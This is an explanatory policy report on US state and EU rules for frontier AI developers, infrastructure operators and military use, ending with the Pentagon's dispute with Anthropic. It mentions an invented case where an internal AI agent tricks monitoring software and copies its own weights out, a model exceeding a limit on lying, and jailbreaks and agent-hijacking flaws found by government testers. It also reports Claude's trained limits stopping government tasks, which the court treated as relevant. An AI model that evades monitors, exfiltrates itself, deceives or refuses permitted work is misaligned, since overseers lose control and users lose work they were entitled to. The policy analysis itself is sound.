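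Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost instead of their use. A small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so a law that ignored small models could give people a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence of how AI abilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in national security risks.

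The objection about size applies to some risks more than others. A modest model that controls the pumps at a waterworks can do more damage than a very capable one that drafts letters, so the setting matters a great deal for accidents. But a developer cannot know during training where customers will use a general-purpose model, and anyone who steals the weights can use them anywhere. The model's abilities are a better guide to the risk of that kind of misuse, and computing power is at least a rough measure of those abilities.

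### How the expert report became SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. Its final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, appeared on 17 June 2025 and endorsed no particular bill. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the report's "trust but verify" approach, as his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes. Until then, the bill had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing centre.

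The "trust" in this design is that each developer writes its own safety policy and chooses its own danger thresholds. The bill set no standard for the content, and developers had only to explain whether and how they handled catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The "verify" part shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. The committee listed the changes that legislators had made to meet opponents' concerns. Among them, they:

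- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue at which most duties begin from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries for the state;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

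The law that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 therefore relies more on trust than its slogan suggests. It provides for verification through incident reports, whistleblower protections and a ban on false statements. The ban works only if someone outside the company can discover that a statement is false.

SB 53 also selects companies by computing power, a method Newsom had criticised in SB 1047. He seems to have accepted it because SB 53 placed a much lighter burden on those companies. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. The legislature also acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks.

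### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company with 30,000 AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need a little over three months to perform that many. Later training counts towards the total. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

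Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold would have to publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework.

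The duties concern only catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
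- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human supervision;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out much of what can go wrong where security is at stake. An AI agent that misconfigures a utility's servers and cuts off a town's power for an afternoon does far too little damage to meet it. If a criminal closely directs a model through an attack on a hospital network, the cyberattack clause doesn't apply, however many people are harmed, because a human supervised the attack. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and this exclusion covers most military and intelligence work.

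### What SB 53 makes developers publish

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer will then apply, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights, its response to incidents and the risks of using models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

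Companies do not need California's approval for the framework or for changes to it. A company could set a threshold that no model is likely to reach, and the law would then hold the company to that threshold. The duty to comply still gives legal force to a document that companies could previously ignore.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. A developer can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains all this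 information.

A "substantially modified" version of an old model also needs a report. Each large developer's framework explains how the company decides whether a modification is substantial. New York City similarly let employers decide whether its hiring-audit law covered them. Unlike in New York, outsiders can read the developer's criteria and compare them with what it does.

### What SB 53 sends only to the state

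SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone outside the company, so a model that only the developer's staff use needs no transparency report. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and tells the office about. Because the law says "any", a developer that made no assessment in a quarter would have nothing to summarise. The law narrows this gap by requiring the developer's framework to describe how it assesses internal risks, and requiring the developer to follow that description.

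Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds of incident, most of which count only if someone has been harmed. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

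The report gives the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. California's public-records law does not cover these reports or the internal-use summaries. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymised and combined information. Because so few companies are covered, the office may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

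### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact parts of its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

This is better than the voluntary practice, in which a company could leave out an embarrassing result. A reader who sees "test results removed to protect trade secrets" at least knows that results exist and can ask why a competitor published its own. But nobody outside the company checks the redaction beforehand, and the Office of Emergency Services does not receive the full text under SB 53. The five-year rule mainly helps investigators who already have a reason to demand the full text.

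The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. This would protect a developer whose careful test missed a danger, but not one that ran five tests and knowingly presented the best result as typical, if the difference was material.

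### New York's detail and Illinois's auditors

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so she agreed on changes with legislators before signing it that December. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced most of the original text with California's.

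The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California's law requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" them. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees from the large developers it oversees, will administer the law. It can also write rules that require further reports, a general power that California's office lacks. Large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts every two years, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed, so outsiders can see which companies consider themselves covered.

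Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer must give the auditor unredacted copies of the published documents and whatever else the auditor reasonably needs, but it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the premises.

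The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. As METR reads this, the auditor checks that the developer followed its framework but does not judge whether its models are safe, so a developer with a lax framework could pass.

The Illinois Act addresses only part of the conflict of interest that the Gujarat pollution experiment exposed. A developer is not allowed to tie the auditor's fee to the result, but it still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The developer also redacts the report before sending it to the state. The Act lets officials ask for access to the report "with redactions", but gives them no clear right to the full version.

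### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Signing it is voluntary. A company that does not sign has to show compliance in another way and may face more requests for information and access, according to guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

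The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers decisions about releasing models as well as documentation. A company that signs it normally has to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and add a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again. The company defines "acceptable" itself but must justify the definition to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models.

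The company sends that justification to the AI Office in a Model Report before the model goes on sale. The report must also state the conditions under which the justification would stop being valid, which is close to what Brundage and colleagues want from auditors. It includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and describes any use of the model to develop or test other models. The public may get much less, because a signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

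The Code gives outside researchers terms that none of the American laws offer. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. They promise not to sue or block evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not threatening public safety. They normally cannot delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code before their 2026 talks about what embedded evaluators could publish, though these terms may not cover evaluators who work inside a company.

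The table compares the four sets of rules. The European deadlines and the conditions for publication come from METR's comparison. The exceptions to outside evaluation also appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | More than 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions in both directions; no revenue test |
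| Public documents | Framework; transparency report by the day of release | Same, with a detailed framework | Same as California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary |
| Confidential documents | Internal-use summaries, normally quarterly; incident reports | Same as California | Same as California | Full framework; Model Report before release; incident reports |
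| Incident deadlines | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| Outside assessment | Not required, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | Same as California | Annual audit of compliance | Independent evaluation of new models, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or no qualified evaluator can be found |
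| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |

In California, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery. In New York and Illinois, it runs from the time the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder for a company to delay its report by prolonging an internal investigation.

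Europe's two-day deadline matters most to a power company because it covers serious disruption of critical infrastructure whether or not anyone is hurt. The same disruption would usually be too small to qualify under the three states' laws.

### One company's filings in a year

Northlight is an invented developer operating in 2028, when all four sets of rules will apply if nobody changes them. It exceeds every threshold, operates in all three states and has signed the EU Code. It releases a model on 14 June. On 12 September its engineers find that an AI agent used inside the company has tricked the monitoring software and copied its own weights to an outside server. Nobody is hurt or in immediate danger. Northlight concludes that the deception has materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes the event reportable in the three states. Under the Code, the copying of the weights is a serious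 cybersecurity breach.

| Date in 2028 | Filing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Framework, now also required by Illinois; annual renewal of the ownership statement | Public; Illinois |
| End of March, June, September and December | Summary of risk assessments for internal use | California, New York and Illinois |
| Before 14 June | Model Report | EU AI Office |
| 14 June | Transparency report, inside the system card | Public |
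| 15 September | Incident report, within 72 hours | New York and Illinois |
| 17 September | Incident report, within 5 days | EU AI Office |
| 27 September | Incident report, within 15 days | California |
| 15 October | Progress report, four weeks after the first | EU AI Office |
| 31 October | Stricter framework, adopted on 1 October, with a justification | Public |
| 15 December | Audit summary and redacted report, 30 days after the auditor delivers it | Public; Illinois |
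| 26 December | Final incident report, 60 days after Northlight resolves the problem on 27 October | EU AI Office |

Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model. Both descriptions fit Northlight's situation. It sends six reports about one incident and twelve internal-use summaries, but the definitions match, so its lawyers can write one account of the incident and send it to all three states on 15 September. In practice, Northlight then works to the strictest deadline everywhere, and California's extra 12 days make no difference.

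The European reports take more work because they must include the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. All three states allow officials to accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard, which could reduce the number of filings. Illinois allows this only if the federal standard also includes independent audits.

None of the six incident reports is public. A customer who reads everything on Northlight's website would see a new framework in October and perhaps a cautious mention of monitoring in the justification for it. The states would include the incident in their next annual reports without naming the company. A water company that used the same agent would learn of the incident in time to protect itself only if Northlight or an official chose to warn it.

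### What the first year shows

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with it, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond the law. This may encourage ambition, since the company can make tentative promises without risking a fine, but readers have to check which document a promise appears in before relying on it.

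In the AI Safety Index, only the five American-owned companies have published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This is consistent with the law's reach, but all five had frameworks before January 2026, so the law did not cause them to start, though it may have discouraged them from stopping.

The most specific allegation of a breach came in February 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it classed as "high" in cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that this classification required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had failed to comply with its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

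OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous, said its tests had not shown such independence in the model, and told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. Critics answered that the wording was clear and that OpenAI should have amended it before the release if the company meant something else.

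The dispute is over the meaning of a document that OpenAI wrote and was the first to interpret. The law's good-faith defence covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so an honest misreading would not necessarily excuse a breach. But an ambiguous rule is much harder to enforce than a clear one. The case gives every developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, and New York's demand for detail can only partly offset that incentive.

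Outsiders cannot yet judge how well the confidential duties are working. They cannot check whether each large developer sent its internal-use summaries or whether the summaries were useful, and California's first annual report on incidents is not due until 2027. They also cannot see the full reports that the Code's signatories send to the AI Office. Mistral, for instance, had signed the Code but published no safety framework by June 2026. If one of its models poses systemic risk under the AI Act, Mistral must give the AI Office a framework, and may already have done so.

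The Code's coverage is also incomplete. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list. The AI Act still binds these companies if they offer sufficiently powerful models in Europe, but the AI Office could not use its enforcement powers during the first year. Those powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

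### Whether the laws add anything to existing promises

Supporters of SB 53 supplied much of the evidence that it only wrote existing practice into law. Wiener's announcement said that the bill would "codify" the developers' voluntary commitments, and its findings state that the major developers already publish frameworks as an industry best practice. The Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch", and Anthropic supported it. A company that already published a framework and system cards could meet the public duties with a few additions and still choose its own tests and thresholds. On this view, the law mainly added paperwork, so some industry groups could oppose it as a burden while critics on the other side doubted that it would prevent any harm.

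But the commitments had not bound everyone equally. A large developer that released a new frontier model today without a safety report, as xAI did with Grok 4, or published the report weeks late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would violate California's SB 53. When xAI released a programming model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, it faced only criticism. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could ask a court to decide whether such a limit applied to the model.

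The laws also give officials information that companies seldom volunteered. Before 2026, no American developer had to tell a state government about the risks of models that only its staff used, or report within days that such a model had evaded the developer's monitoring. Officials may learn from the quarterly summaries that several companies have the same weakness, a pattern no single company could see. To do so, they will need staff who can understand the summaries, and an emergency-management office does not normally employ people who study AI models.

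A duty to disclose that applies to every large developer also removes the option to stay silent, which firms of middling quality tend to choose when disclosure is voluntary but costly. But buyers benefit only if they can compare the disclosures, and two developers can both report "no catastrophic risk found" after tests of very different difficulty.

The strongest reason to doubt these laws is that a company risks more by making a binding promise than a voluntary one, so it may promise less. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes a justification. Companies have weakened their promises to pause, but not clearly for this reason. In April 2025, before SB 53 covered safety policies, OpenAI gave itself room to adjust its safeguards in response to competitors. Anthropic also tied its change to what competitors do. Still, a legislature that wants firm promises probably has to set a minimum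 for their content, as the EU has begun to do with its measurable risk tiers. New York's new office may be able to do something similar from January 2027, because it can require developers to report more than the statute lists.

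## AI in critical infrastructure, armed forces and intelligence agencies, 2023 to 2026

The state laws and the EU Code of Practice bind the company that trains a frontier model. A power company or an army that uses the model decides what to connect it to, and usually knows much less than the developer about how it behaves. For infrastructure, European law divides the duties between developer and operator, while American law has put most of them on the operator. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are largely exempt from both systems and rely on internal rules, confidential tests and contracts.

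### How European law divides the duties

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component protects people or equipment but is not needed for the service to work. The Act's preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A tool that forecasts electricity demand would usually fall outside the definition, even though a bad forecast can contribute to a blackout.

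Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must assess the risks, document the design and tests, build in logs and human oversight, and explain in written instructions how accurate the system is and when it is likely to fail. The operator must follow those instructions, assign trained people to supervise the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it seems dangerous.

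In the EU, providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance, so no independent assessor has to examine a system before it goes on sale. Providers register their systems with national authorities instead of in the EU-wide database. This limits what the public can see, but a public list of which waterworks use which software would help attackers.

Providers often build their products on a third company's general-purpose model. The Act requires the model's developer to give the provider enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. If a water company buys a chatbot meant for office work and connects it to the pumps that add chlorine, it changes the chatbot's purpose. The water company then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to document a model it did not train. The original supplier must help, unless it has clearly specified that customers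 may not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence to that effect in the terms of service can leave the water company with all of the provider's duties but little of the information it needs to meet them.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This is a fair reason for a delay, but the delay has a lasting effect. A system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt unless its maker later changes the design significantly, and industrial equipment can stay in use for decades. Systems meant for public authorities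 have a separate deadline in 2030.

Once the regime applies, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the system has caused a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. An operator that discovers such an incident must immediately tell the provider and the authorities. The word "irreversible" could exclude most blackouts, since engineers can usually restore power the same day.

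### The American rule on cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require operators to report cyberattacks, but it does not cover AI as such. Operators will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline for finishing it. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, CISA can require reports only from civilian federal agencies.

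The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*, and many commenters asked for a narrower scope. Utilities complain in particular that one incident can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out.

Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), an operator that honestly reports an attack is in a better legal position than one that hides it. The Act bars the use of these reports as evidence in lawsuits and exempts them from public-records requests. It also lets the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) subpoena a company that fails to report.

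The Act fits AI failures less well. It defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", so it may not cover an AI system that misreads a sensor and opens the wrong valve while acting with its operator's authority. On CISA's revised reporting form, introduced in November 2026, operators state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. An operator whose own AI agent caused an incident would have to decide whether the agent counts as an insider.

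### What an operator needs from a developer

In December 2025, CISA and agencies from six other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as valves and turbines. The document advises operators to understand how AI can fail, consider whether a given job needs it, set up governance and testing, and keep people in charge, with manual control as a fallback. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, a co-author, singles out the risks that process models will drift over time and that AI systems will bypass safety processes. Drift occurs when a plant changes but its model isn't updated. For example, a model trained on readings from a river may dose the water badly after the town switches to a reservoir.

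The guidance is voluntary, so an operator has to obtain most of what it needs through its contract with the supplier.

| The operator's task | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|
| Decide whether to let the system control equipment | Failure rates under similar conditions, and a list of known faults |
| Supervise it | Signs that an output is unreliable, and a way to turn off the AI while the plant keeps running |
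| Check updates before using them | Advance notice, a fixed version, and the right to delay or reverse a change |
| Report an incident within two or three days | Logs of what the system read and did, and someone who can interpret them at short notice |
| Protect itself from faults found elsewhere | Prompt warnings about failures at other customers |

The operator's own tests cannot replace the developer's failure rates. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* still consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

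(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean tests, a water company can rule out only failure rates above about 1 percent. If the system makes 200 decisions a day, a 1 percent failure rate would mean two bad decisions daily. To rule out failure rates above one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean tests, and it would have to start again after any update that changed the model's behaviour. A developer with thousands of customers can collect this much evidence from ordinary use, although results from other plants may not apply to the company's own.

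The frontier laws do little to fill the gap, because the assessments they make public cover catastrophic risk, not how often a model makes ordinary errors such as misreading a pressure gauge.

### Exemptions for defence and intelligence

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble adds that international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, the Act does apply if an army lends its surveillance software to a city's police to investigate ordinary crime.

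In the United States, the Pentagon mostly governs its own AI. Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

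A White House framework of October 2024, which covered intelligence agencies, banned some uses of AI, such as taking people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and told agencies to keep an inventory of their high-impact systems. President Trump ordered a review of the previous administration's AI policies three months later, so outsiders cannot assume that every part of the framework still applies. The White House's April 2025 rules for AI in federal agencies exclude national security systems.

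On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Under this term, a supplier has no contractual say over how the military uses its model, as long as the use is legal.

### The double black box

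In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has advised the National Security Council, argues that security agencies' use of AI creates two barriers to oversight. The first is secrecy, which stops the public from seeing what an agency does. Democracies normally deal with this by letting a few people with security clearances, such as legislators and inspectors, question officials. The second barrier is the model's opacity, which may leave an analyst unable to explain, even to a senator with every clearance, why the software marked someone as a suspected agent.

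One reply is that human judgement is opaque too, and that overseers can measure a system's error rate without understanding its workings. This works for a program that identifies tanks in photographs, because someone can later check whether a tank was there. Errors are much harder to measure in a list of suspected spies, because the agency seldom learns which people on the list were innocent and almost never learns about the spies the software missed.

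Deeks has proposed a statute, modelled on the rules for covert action, that would require the president to approve the riskiest uses of AI and notify the intelligence committees of Congress. The existing substitutes for public scrutiny all depend to some extent on the agencies they are meant to check.

Inspectors general can read classified files and interview staff. But the law allows the Secretary of Defense to stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general if national security requires it, provided Congress is told. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

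When Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, a statute required the Pentagon to tell several congressional committees which milder measures it had considered and why they would not work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon sent six identical letters that did not discuss this. The committees did not ask for more information.

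Of these substitutes, classified testing is probably the most useful for judging whether a system works. Before the Pentagon uses a new version of Claude in operations, its own testers and outside cloud companies check the model's security and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, which avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a developer picks its own auditor. But the Pentagon is judging a system it wants to use, and in May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its independent office for operational testing by about half.

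### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

Governments also test models that are not yet in military use. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the United States followed with what is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American center access to major new models before and after release. The British institute has similar arrangements.

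In 2025, tests by the American centre found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way past the agent's own defences could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that they were getting harder to find. Finding one took its experts about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute did not name the models, so a hospital choosing between them could not use the result.

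Both governments set up their testing bodies without the power to demand access to a model or block its release. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did use the Defense Production Act to make companies report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them.

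When testing is voluntary, companies can share unfinished models and embarrassing results without creating a public record, and officials can start before a legislature has decided what to require. However, as in METR's pilot, a company can withdraw if it dislikes the findings or the government.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing, a programme to use the model for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials in several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed cooperation with White House officials. Around that time, news outlets reported that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies' use of Mythos and that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

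No federal law required Anthropic to brief anyone about Mythos. It briefed government officials while the government was arguing in two courts that Anthropic was too dangerous a supplier for its military.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work. Anthropic's terms allowed Pentagon users some uses that the company forbids to most customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

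That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not foreseen the surveillance AI would make possible. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic had offered exceptions, but only if officials called the company for permission in real time.

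On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. Formal designations under two statutes followed on 3 March, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

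| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Any of several listed acts, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
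| Anthropic's free-speech claim | Upheld: the government retaliated against criticism | Rejected: the exclusion followed from refusing a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found almost no evidence to support the designation. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut down or alter Claude during a military operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it could not reach models once they were on the Pentagon's systems. It then argued that the company might deliver a "poisoned" update. Judge Lin pointed out in her order that many software suppliers could do the same. She also cited an email about the draft contract that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation,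 in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here".

The Pentagon said on 3 September that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). Three weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled on the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion rests on the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. One case the government relied on involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Judge Lin considered the incident a mistake that Anthropic had worked to fix.

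Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's answer to the point about access, which was that Anthropic shapes each new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also found Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant, because the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that words such as "sabotage" show that Congress meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

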